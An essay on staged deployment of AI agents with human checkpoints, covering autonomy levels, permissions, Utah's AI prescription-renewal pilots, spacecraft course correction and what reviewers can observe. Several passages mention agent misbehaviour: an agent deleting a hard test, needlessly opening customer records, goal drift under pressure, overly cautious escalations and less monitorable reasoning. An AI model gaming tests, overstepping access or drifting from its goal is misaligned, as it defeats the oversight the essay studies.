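# Staged Deployment of AI Agents with Human Checkpoints When Prediction Is Imperfect

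## What stages, checkpoints and prediction mean

In staged deployment, people give an AI agent little freedom at first, review what it does, and give it more if the review goes well. They also check its work at set points during a task. An AI agent here means a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government.

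The usual argument for staged deployment is that it makes forecasting unnecessary. Nobody can confidently predict what an agent will do ten thousand tasks from now, but perhaps nobody has to if people see each error and correct it along the way, as flight controllers correct a spacecraft's course. Whether this argument is right depends on what a reviewer judges at a checkpoint and which forecast is supposed to be unnecessary. Both are easier to see in a single small job.

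### One agent and one fault

The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent sold by Anthropic, describes a short task. The instruction is to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. A test is a small program that checks whether other code does what it should. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It opens the file and the related tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again. All three pass. It then reports the fix in a one-line message and stops.

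An action is one use of one tool, such as running the tests, opening a file or editing one. A tool is software through which the agent can read or change something outside itself. The language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns a request in that text into a command and feeds the result back to the model. Reid and colleagues describe the cycle as planning, acting, observing and repeating.

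A run, which some authors call a trajectory, is everything an agent does on one task, from instruction to finish. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents that repair software, defines it as an ordered sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Each action aᵢ produces an observation oᵢ, such as a compiler message or a test result, which informs the choice of aᵢ₊₁. The steps are therefore not set in advance. If one test had failed instead of three, the agent might have opened different files. People can still record the run, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to log every reasoning step, tool call and observation, and to keep the logs at least until the rollout is over.

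A permission is a rule that determines whether the harness carries out an action at once, waits for someone to agree, or refuses. The owner of the agent above might let it read any file, make it ask before editing one, and block it from the network. A refusal need not end the run. In Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message in place of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. The owner can also cap the length of a run. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

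Now suppose the file belongs to a company that sells concert tickets, and the fault is keeping some customers from logging in. Correcting the file on an engineer's laptop doesn't help them until the fix goes into the company's shared code and from there to the servers that customers use. Coding work tends to end with this kind of step. In the sessions with real users that *SWE-chat* (2026) collects, the agent's last tool calls before it reports back are most often commands that record a change or send it to the shared copy. This step can also be harder to undo than the ones before it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing, so the user can undo an edit, but Anthropic warns that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases and live services.

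An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. The ticket company could therefore set the same agent, with the same model, to suggest fixes, send them to the shared code, or put them live by itself.

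### Two kinds of human checkpoint

The company will probably change those settings over time. Each period in which the agent works under fixed limits on its tasks, permissions, users and review is a stage. People can step in at two quite different places.

An in-run checkpoint is a point in a run where the agent waits for a person to approve, correct or stop it. At the ticket company, the harness holds the corrected login code until an engineer has read the changed lines. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe three common arrangements. In the first, a person approves a consequential action before the agent takes it. In the second, the agent acts, and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or carries on. In the third, the agent runs freely and halts only on a warning sign, such as being about to touch sensitive data or do something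 irreversible. The operator can choose a different arrangement for each task and each tool.

The word "waits" matters, because a good deal of review no longer involves a person. Claude Code has a Manual mode, in which it stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. With Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company announced that new sessions on most of its paid plans would instead start in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews the actions, beginning on 14 August. Anthropic now lists auto mode as the built-in start for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. That is still a check on the agent, but it becomes an in-run checkpoint only when it hands the question to a human being. (Programmers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of files, and AI developers for a saved copy of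 a model. Neither is meant here.)

A stage gate is the human decision, between two stages, to widen, hold or narrow an agent's autonomy. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) traces the device to Cooper's work of 1990 and describes its basic form, in which reviewers assess a proposal and its evidence, then decide the next step. For an agent, the proposal is to give it more freedom, and the evidence is mostly the record of its runs so far. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) calls for basing each move on demonstrated reliability rather than an assumption that the agent is ready. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, an agent earns autonomy and can lose it, for instance when an upgrade of the underlying model makes its results worse.

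An in-run checkpoint is for judging a piece of work, while a stage gate is for judging whether the agent should have more freedom. An agent can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the engineer reads the login fix and the next fifty-nine fixes, finds them all correct and lets them through. Her manager then considers letting the agent send fixes to the shared code without asking, and reads the full logs of all sixty runs. In four of them, the agent had opened a file of customer records that it didn't need, and nothing in the changed lines showed this. The manager would be right to keep the agent at its current stage, even though all sixty fixes passed the in-run checkpoint.

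Conversely, a manager can give an agent more autonomy even after a run fails at its checkpoint. Suppose the engineer rejects the login fix because it would lock out everyone with an older phone. The manager might still reasonably widen the agent's autonomy for small faults of this kind if this was one of two rejections in sixty, the agent had pointed out the problem itself both times, and nothing else in the logs looks wrong.

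The manager's question also covers the engineer's role. *READY or Not* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether an agent qualifies for a given workflow, evaluates the agent together with the rules for when people step in. An agent that is fit for use when an engineer reads every change may be unfit without her review, and widening the agent's use often removes that review.

### Three things one might predict

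People who say an agent's behaviour is hard to predict may mean any of three things, and the difficulty is very different for each.

Prediction may mean predicting an agent's next action. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which tool a model was about to call, so that a system could start the tool early and save waiting time. Just after Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, began to reason, they split off a copy, forced it to name a tool call at once, and compared that guess with what the model did when it had finished reasoning. Across five benchmarks, the copy got the name of the tool right between 74.6% and 99.6% of the time, and the exact contents of the call right between 7.6% and 83.9% of the time. The 7.6% figure comes from GAIA, a set of questions that here involved real web searches, where accuracy for contents rose to 97.5% by the end of the model's reasoning.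 So one can often tell early on that the ticket company's agent is about to run a command, but it may not be clear until just before the command runs whether it will delete a scratch file or the customer database.

Or they may mean the rate at which a certain kind of failure will occur across many runs. The company might expect one fix in two hundred to break something else, without knowing which one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, separates this aim from stress-testing, which puts a model into situations that will almost never arise to see what it does. A forecast of a rate concerns ordinary use, and the paper gives its forecasts in cases per 100,000 turns of conversation. Even a perfectly accurate rate doesn't show how easy it is to predict which runs will succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023)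 imagines several systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time. For one of them, a single feature of the task (how winding the route is) predicts success quite well, while others are harder to anticipate. A reviewer with limited hours would much prefer the first system, because she would know which tasks to check.

Or they may mean behaviour under conditions the agent has not yet met: a new kind of task, wider permissions, different users. Every expansion at a stage gate creates such conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows with a small example why an agent's record may not be enough to predict what it will do in them. An AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Assume the system has learned exactly how each treatment turns out in these patients and always picks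 the one it expects to do better. With the paper's probabilities, A goes well for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system prescribes B.

Suppose every patient now also takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues give two models of how the body works that both fit every observation of the original patients. Under the first model, B now leads to a good outcome in 80% of cases and A in 20%. Under the second, A leads to a good outcome in 80% of cases and B in 40%. The system could have learned either model, so someone who had watched it treat the original patients for years without a mistake could not say what it would prescribe to the new ones. Past behaviour still partly determines what such a system will do in a new setting, and sometimes an observer can rule out certain choices, but in this example they can't rule out either A or B.

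### The argument

Advocates of staged deployment mostly concede that prediction about new conditions is poor, but claim that people can still deploy agents safely. OpenAI makes this case clearly in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which covers models that work by themselves for hours or longer. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", the company writes, so developers should pair tests before release with limited, monitored use. They should keep the ability to intervene, pause or roll back, and should use what they learn to improve their tests and safeguards before they expand access.

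The argument for this practice concludes that staged deployment with human checkpoints is acceptably safe even though nobody can predict the agent's later behaviour well. "Acceptably" allows for some errors. The ticket company can tolerate a bad fix that an engineer reverses in ten minutes, but not the publication of its customers' card numbers. The argument needs five premises.

1. Reviewers can observe what matters at the checkpoint. If the only sign of trouble is in a log that the engineer does not see, her care in reading the changed lines is no help.
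2. People can bound the agent's behaviour as far as the next checkpoint. Review happens at intervals, so something else has to keep the damage small in between.
3. The record of one stage is evidence about the next. Without this a stage gate has nothing to go on, and the manager might as well widen the agent's autonomy by the calendar.
4. Reviewers notice what is wrong and act on it. An error can be in plain view and still get past, since people who check AI output sometimes miss its mistakes, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out.
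5. People can still stop or undo what is wrong. The right verdict is worth little if it comes after the card numbers are public.

Two of these premises are predictions. Bounding an agent until the next checkpoint means forecasting what it will not do, or will not be able to do, in that short time. Treating the record of one stage as evidence about the next means forecasting behaviour under conditions that are at least partly new. The argument therefore still relies on prediction, but it replaces one long forecast with a series of shorter ones, which need to be good enough.

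## How an agent's autonomy is widened in stages

How much people must forecast about an agent's behavior depends on how they design the stages. If a manager gives an agent slightly more freedom and keeps reading most of its work, she has to forecast only a little. Going from reading every change to reading none requires her to forecast much more, even if it is only one stage in her plan.

### What the agent can do, and how much of it alone

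A stage has to settle both an agent's autonomy and its agency, which Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. Agency is what the agent can perceive and affect, given its tools and the information it can reach.

One ranking of agency has five levels. At the lowest, the model can only reason about text that people give it. At the second, it gets safe local tools with no outside access, such as a checker for missing form fields. At the third, it can read outside sources, such as a database of court cases, but can't change them. At the fourth, it can make changes that people can easily undo, such as adding a pending note that a caseworker edits before submitting. At the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final filings.

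Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the role left to the user. Their example is a user researching how people in the United States use generative AI. As an operator, she plans the work and opens the websites herself, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan and splits the work with it, perhaps keeping the data analysis for herself, and can take over the agent's part at any time. As a consultant, she comments on work that the agent leads. She can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over. As an approver, she is needed only before consequential actions, when the agent stops for her approval. As an observer, she watches and can intervene, but the agent no longer waits for her.

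People can make a deployment safer by reducing either the agent's agency or its autonomy. Safin and Balta think an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal page can reasonably run alone, because it can't alter any official record. An agent that alters official records can also be acceptable if an official triggers each step. The hard case is an agent with a lot of agency and a lot of autonomy. More autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct errors, so Safin and Balta argue that agency has to shrink to what the model handles reliably by itself. This seems right to me as a rule of thumb, though they present it as a sketch and have not measured the trade-off.

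Approval also can't make an action reversible. Safin and Balta point out that whether people can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. If an engineer approves a message to every customer and the message is wrong, the customers will still have read it.

### Limits and reviews

The ticket company can limit its coding agent in several ways. It might have the agent fix only bugs in the login pages, let it edit code but not open customer records, and allow just two engineers to assign it work. It might also cap each run at thirty actions and five dollars of computing.

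These limits partly replace the need to predict what the agent will do. The manager doesn't know what it will try, but if the harness blocks the customer database, she knows the agent won't get in by that route before the next review. Caps on spending and length are cruder, since an agent can do plenty of damage in thirty actions, but they stop a bad run from continuing all night. A limit on tasks keeps the agent close to the kind of work people have already reviewed.

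Somebody has to review the agent's work, and when they do it matters. Reviewing actions before they happen can prevent harm, but it takes more time as the agent does more. If the agent does sixty jobs a day with forty actions in each, an engineer who approves every action in ten seconds would spend nearly seven hours a day on approvals, even if her attention never flagged. A company that wants more work from the agent will eventually have her approve only the consequential actions, or review the work afterwards.

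A review afterwards can still cover every piece of work, but by then mistakes can only be repaired. Reading only a sample takes even less effort and gives a manager a rough idea of how often things go wrong, but it is a poor way to find any particular mistake. If the agent makes 1,000 changes a month, five of them break something, and the engineer reads a random tenth, there is about a 59% chance that she reads none of the five.

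Safin and Balta also distinguish a pause, which happens at a set step whatever the agent has produced, from an escalation, which happens when the agent decides it needs a person. Escalation saves a lot of time when most cases are easy, but an agent that is wrong and doesn't recognise it will carry on.

### Moving up and moving back down

A rule for moving an agent to the next stage needs a measure of performance, a pass mark, a minimum number of cases and a person who decides. The people running the scheme should set the pass mark before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to justify whatever score the agent got. The number of cases is not enough by itself, since an agent will reach it whether it has done well or badly.

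A rule for returning an agent to an earlier stage needs a trigger, such as a serious error, a fall in accuracy or a new version of the model, and must specify which stage to return to. This rule is easy to leave out when everyone is focused on promotion. The power to shut the agent down is not a full substitute, because a manager whose only option is to switch off an agent that half the engineering team relies on may tolerate many problems first. Moving back also requires people to review the agent's work again. If the engineers who used to read every change now have other jobs, the company can't return to the earlier stage right away.

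### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried such a scheme on real patients and published many of the details. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with a profession's regulator to relax a rule for one company for a limited time and collect data on what happens. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

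The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the terms. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks Surescripts, a prescription-data service, for a more recent prescription and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines, laboratory tests and changes in her health. If it judges a renewal appropriate, it authorises 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It passes complicated or worrying cases to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one.

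The agreement keeps the system's agency narrow. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which counts 191 drugs on the list of those the system can renew. That list is still fairly broad, with blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives, as well as blood thinners such as apixaban, where a mistake can be serious. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* says pain medication is also excluded, but the signed list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib, all marked for pain.

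Autonomy widens in three phases:

- In phase one, a licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The agreement sets this for the first 250 patients.
- In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself and doctors review every decision afterwards.
- In phase three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

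In Feng and colleagues' terms, the doctor moves from approver to something close to observer between phases one and two, while the list of permitted actions stays the same. Phase two removes the set pause for approval and keeps only the escalations. Under the signed agreement, doctors check every case in phase two, although Fierce Healthcare describes it as a review of a 10% sample.

Accounts of the pilot also differ on whether the threshold of 250 is a total or applies to each class of drug. JD Supra reports 250 per class, while the signed agreement sets 250 patients overall. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions of its own. The office must still approve each advance.

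The change makes the first phase considerably longer. The signed list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so if those are the groups, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group could advance. The change also prevents a problem with the original count, which could have let the system start renewing blood thinners without prior review even if nearly all of the first 250 patients had been renewing blood pressure tablets. It doesn't settle how much 250 good renewals prove about the next ones.

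Under the signed agreement, the company will measure in phase one how often the system approves a request, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The agreement doesn't set a level that any of these must reach. It isn't clear whether a higher approval rate is better, because a system that approves more requests saves doctors more time but may also be missing reasons to stop.

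### The first five months

Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor agreed with about 655 and questioned the other 65 or so. The second doctor agreed with the system on about 43 of these, leaving about 22 renewals that neither doctor endorsed on the information available.

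The first doctors' 91% agreement rate is the better guide to how the system performed. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second doctor saw only the cases where the first had disagreed with the system, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctors accepted, they would probably have questioned some of them. The State of Utah reasonably points out that doctors also disagree with each other. In slides for the medical board, it reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another.

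The system passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, for reasons including complications and the need for new laboratory work, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Doctors found 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The state's slides describe the overcaution as good. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well be sensible, since a needless escalation can delay someone's medicine, but the 91% would then apply only to the earlier version, and doctors would have to measure the new one.

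Doctronic's own doctors made all of these judgements, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The doctors also relied on information the system had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, a doctor reading its notes might have no way to tell. The state has since started an independent review.

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic had reported that its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The company's founders were among the study's authors. The study involved different patients and a different task. The AI had to choose treatments for people who had just fallen ill, whereas a renewal requires deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months. The 99.2% is therefore weak evidence of how well the AI handles renewals, and the drop to 91% doesn't show that the system got worse.

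### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April 2026 called for an immediate suspension. The board objected that nobody had consulted it and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill in phase one. According to News From The States, officials added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could modify or cancel the programme if it missed its safety benchmarks.

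Part of this disagreement is about what to compare the system with. The board compares it with a doctor who assesses the patient, while Doctronic, in its proposal, compares it with ordinary practice, in which, the company argues, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If the company is right, a system that asks eight sets of questions every time could be an improvement even if it sometimes misses things. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers a version of this question by examining whether to require access to the patient's existing health record and what information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The state's slides for the board later listed improved requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

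The state's reply is stronger for phase one than for later phases. A doctor's review of every refill is a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but the plan is to remove that review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised this objection in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

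So far there is little evidence of harm or benefit. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated disagreements between its system and the doctors as posing anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

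In response to the criticism, the office and the board set up a joint working group, and the state removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (used for headaches) and flecainide (used for irregular heartbeats).

### The pilot in late 2026

A doctor still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo. The twelve-month agreement ended that month, and the office had said it would have to decide whether to extend it, since extension was not automatic. It is unclear whether the office did so. On 4 November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported only that the state had kept the programme and dropped the two drugs.

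Utah has approved other pilots, and some of their agreements include the numbers that Doctronic's lacks. Legion Health also renews existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's system goes further. It can diagnose mild or moderate acne and issue new prescriptions, but only for eight creams and gels.

| Pilot | Review before sending | Review of every case afterwards | Later sampling | Agreement needed to leave the first stage |
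|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Above 98% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stop |

The figures for Legion come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which also requires agreement above 99% in Legion's second stage. A hard stop is a rule that automatically blocks a patient or refers them to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant or under 18.

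Doctronic's 91% would fail both pass marks. Legion's allows at most four disagreements with doctors in 250 requests, whereas a 91% rate would mean about 22. The 97% would pass Nolla's mark and fail Legion's. The comparison is rough, since the pilots cover different drugs and may not count agreement in the same way. But it shows that the people setting a pass mark also need to decide whose agreement counts.

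The newer pilots also have more outside scrutiny. Nolla's company met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay. Third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

Nolla's pilot also has a rule for reducing the system's autonomy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's terms for pilots of this kind require a company to report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. The system then loses its autonomy immediately, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such automatic rule. The office can demand a plan to fix a problem, add safeguards, or end the agreement at any time and for any reason. But if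 doctors began to disagree with Doctronic's system more often in phase two, officials would have to decide then how much disagreement to allow, while patients were already relying on the system.

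## Measured trajectories and agent behaviour compared

The doctors in Utah judge each renewal against their own opinion of what the patient needs, and they sometimes disagree. Flight controllers can judge more easily because they know where a spacecraft should be and can measure how many kilometres off it is. Checkpoints make up for imperfect prediction in spaceflight, so it is the natural place to start testing the first premise, that reviewers can observe what matters.

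### Correcting a course

If we ignore gravity, a spacecraft that starts a three-day trip with a sideways velocity error of 1 metre per second will be about 86 km off its planned path after one day and will miss its target by about 259 km. The controllers don't need to have foreseen the error, as long as they notice it while they can still correct it.

After one day they measure the craft's position and velocity and fire its engine. The burn has to cancel the 1 m/s drift and add 0.5 m/s in the opposite direction to bring the craft back across the 86 km in the remaining two days. A perfect burn of 1.5 m/s would remove the whole miss. If the burn is off by 0.1 m/s, the craft arrives about 17 km from the target two days later. That correction still removes more than 90% of the miss, and a second could remove most of the rest.

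Waiting makes the correction larger. For a velocity error v on a trip of length T, a burn at time t has to supply v·T/(T − t). For a 1 m/s error on a three-day trip, that is 1.5 m/s after one day, 3 m/s after two days and 72 m/s an hour before arrival. But any error left by a later burn has less time to grow. A leftover error of 0.1 m/s causes a miss of 17 km after a burn on day one and 9 km after a burn on day two. The controllers can calculate both effects beforehand and pick the best time.

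This is possible because a craft's position and velocity are enough to predict its path as it coasts. Two identical craft at the same place with the same velocity will coast along the same path, however they got there. Position and velocity make up the craft's state, the set of quantities that, together with known laws of motion, determines what a system does next. Once a burn has corrected them, the earlier error has no further effect, apart from the fuel used to correct it.

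### Apollo 11

Apollo 11's flight to the Moon in July 1969 went much like the example, except that gravity made the error grow faster. According to NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Report* (1969), the engine firing that sent the craft out of Earth orbit was accurate to about 0.5 m/s. This error changed the predicted closest approach to the Moon from 1,331 km to 1,660 km, a difference of about 330 km. In a straight line, the same error would have grown to only about 130 km over the 73-hour trip.

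The controllers and crew kept measuring the craft's trajectory during the flight. According to NASA's record of the second day, mission control put the craft 173,875 km from Earth, moving at 1,718 m/s, at 21 hours and 40 minutes into the flight. Ground stations tracked the craft by radio, and the crew used a sextant to sight stars against the Earth's horizon so that the onboard computer could calculate their position independently.

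The flight plan included four chances to correct the course on the way out. At the first, the craft needed a burn of 5.2 m/s. The controllers calculated that waiting about fifteen hours for the second would raise this only to 6.5 m/s, so they skipped the first. The straight-line formula gives a rise of 31%, while the real figure was 24%. The single burn that followed put the closest approach at 114 km, against a target of 111 km. The remaining error was too small to be worth correcting, so the controllers skipped the last two chances.

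They could safely skip a checkpoint because they knew how much harm the delay would do, but the manager at the ticket company doesn't know this when skipping a week of reading logs.

Even on Apollo 11, the controllers did not know the lunar module's position and velocity perfectly. Undocking gave the module small pushes that nobody allowed for in its next burn, and NASA reports that the resulting errors carried over into the estimates at the start of the powered descent. By the coordinates in the report, the module landed about 6.6 km from the planned point, which was close enough on a broad plain.

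### Mars Climate Orbiter

Small pushes did far more damage to Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that NASA launched towards Mars in December 1998. Flywheels kept the craft steady, and it occasionally fired thrusters so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also nudged the craft off its path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that ground software gave these nudges in pound-seconds, while the navigators' program treated the figures as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every nudge by a factor of 4.45.

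The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because the solar panel stuck out on one side and sunlight kept turning the craft. Each firing moved the craft a little farther from where the navigators thought it was, according to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009).

The tracking data did not reveal this because the navigators measured the craft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from the Earth. Most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The navigators therefore measured one part of the velocity very well but relied on the faulty file for much of the rest.

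Within about a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, the navigators could see that something was wrong with them. One of their three methods of calculating the path kept putting it closer to Mars than the others did. The craft also computed the nudges correctly on board and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of these data until long after launch. They dealt with the conflicts by email instead of the formal system for reporting problems, and never resolved them.

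The last planned correction, on 15 September, was supposed to bring the craft to 226 km above Mars at its closest. Over the next week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km. An hour before arrival, it was as low as 110 km. The craft needed to stay at least 80 km up to survive. After losing it, the team repeated the calculation in the right units and got 57 km.

Every estimate before arrival was above the 80 km minimum, so a reviewer who compared each one with that minimum would have approved the craft every time. The warning sign was that the estimates kept falling when nothing in the navigators' model should have made them fall.

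Staff discussed a fifth correction shortly before arrival but did not carry it out. The team had not finished the analysis and tests, and the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time to send and check new commands. A changed orbit might also have made the craft late for its next job, relaying signals for another Mars mission. NASA's board adds that staff did not fully understand how critical the correction was. Edward Stone, then director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), blamed the loss on an "inability to recognize and correct this simple error", in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*.

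So known physics and regular checks did not save the orbiter. A checkpoint works only if reviewers measure the right thing and prepare the correction before they need it.

### How often to check when errors grow

In the straight-line example, the miss grows by the same distance each day. Other errors grow in proportion to their size. If an agent puts a wrong price in a table and then uses that table to fill in two more, each of the new mistakes can produce others. Suppose an error of size ε grows as ε·exp(λt), where t is time and λ is the growth rate, and let Δ be the largest error that people can still correct. The next check must then come within

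(1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε).

If an error of size 1 doubles every day (λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per day) and people can correct errors up to size 100, they have 6.6 days before the error grows too large to correct. If they measure ten times more precisely, so that the undetected error after a check is 0.1, they gain only 3.3 days. If the error instead grew by a fixed amount each day, measuring the craft's velocity ten times more precisely would give them ten times as long.

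Slowing the error's growth helps much more. If the error doubles every two days instead of every day, the interval grows from 6.6 to 13.3 days. People also need time within that interval to understand and repair what they find. If the repair takes two days, the check in the first example has to come within 4.6 days.

For an agent, ε would be the error that remains after a check, including anything the reviewer missed. λ would be how fast a mistake compounds as the agent keeps working, and Δ would be the largest error that people can still correct. This is a helpful way to think about review intervals, but it is hard to assign numbers to these quantities because there is no common unit for deviations as different as a wrong price, an unnecessary look at customer records and a deleted test.

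An agent's error may not grow smoothly either. A spacecraft drifts off course gradually, but an agent can go from no error to a deleted database in one command. Shortening the review interval can't prevent this unless someone checks the command before it runs. The formula applies only to mistakes that build up over many steps, and even then someone has to estimate λ.

### What people can observe about an agent

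An agent's actions are the easiest part of its behaviour to record, because they all pass through the harness. If the ticket company keeps complete logs, its manager can see which commands the agent ran and in what order. She can't tell from them why the agent ran a command, or what it would have done if the result had been different. She may also miss steps the agent should have taken but didn't, such as making a backup, because they leave no log entry. Some runs also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

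The changed files are shorter and easier to read, but they don't show what the agent looked at on the way or sent elsewhere, so the engineer missed the four needless visits to customer records.

The company ultimately cares about outcomes, such as whether customers can log in again after a fix. But outcomes often arrive late, and a good one may be partly due to luck. If an agent leaves a password in the shared code, for example, no harm is visible until somebody finds it.

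Many models also write out reasoning before they act, and for most reviewers this is the best available indication of what an agent is about to do. A reviewer who reads "the test is hard to pass, so I will delete it" can stop the agent in time. But a model can act on considerations it hasn't written down, and what it writes may not match what it does. The usefulness of the reasoning can also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning it was less useful for detecting misbehaviour. A company that relied on reading the reasoning would have weaker oversight after such an upgrade, even if its logs, reviewers and rules stayed the same.

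Internal activations are the numbers a model computes between reading its input and producing the next piece of text. Whoever runs the model can record all of them exactly, though customers of a commercial model usually can't. The recorded numbers are hard to interpret. Researchers can train a detector for a pattern associated with deception, for example, but they need examples in which they already know whether the model was deceptive, and the detector may not work on cases unlike those.

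People can therefore observe a great deal about an agent, some of it more precisely than Apollo's controllers could observe their spacecraft. But they lack a short list of quantities, like position and velocity, from which they could tell how far off course the agent is and where it is heading.

### Attempts to measure drift

Some researchers have built situations in which they can measure how far an agent has strayed from its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Their agent managed the investments of an imaginary firm. Its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before work begins, gave it the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of its holdings. The two goals called for different stocks. As the simulated quarters passed,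 the agent received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch.

The researchers first ran the agent without pressure and recorded what share of its budget went into stocks that suited its goal. Then they ran it with pressure and took the difference between the two shares. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. A score of 0 meant no drift, and 1 was the maximum.

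The tests used four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding two sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other significantly reduced drift for every model.

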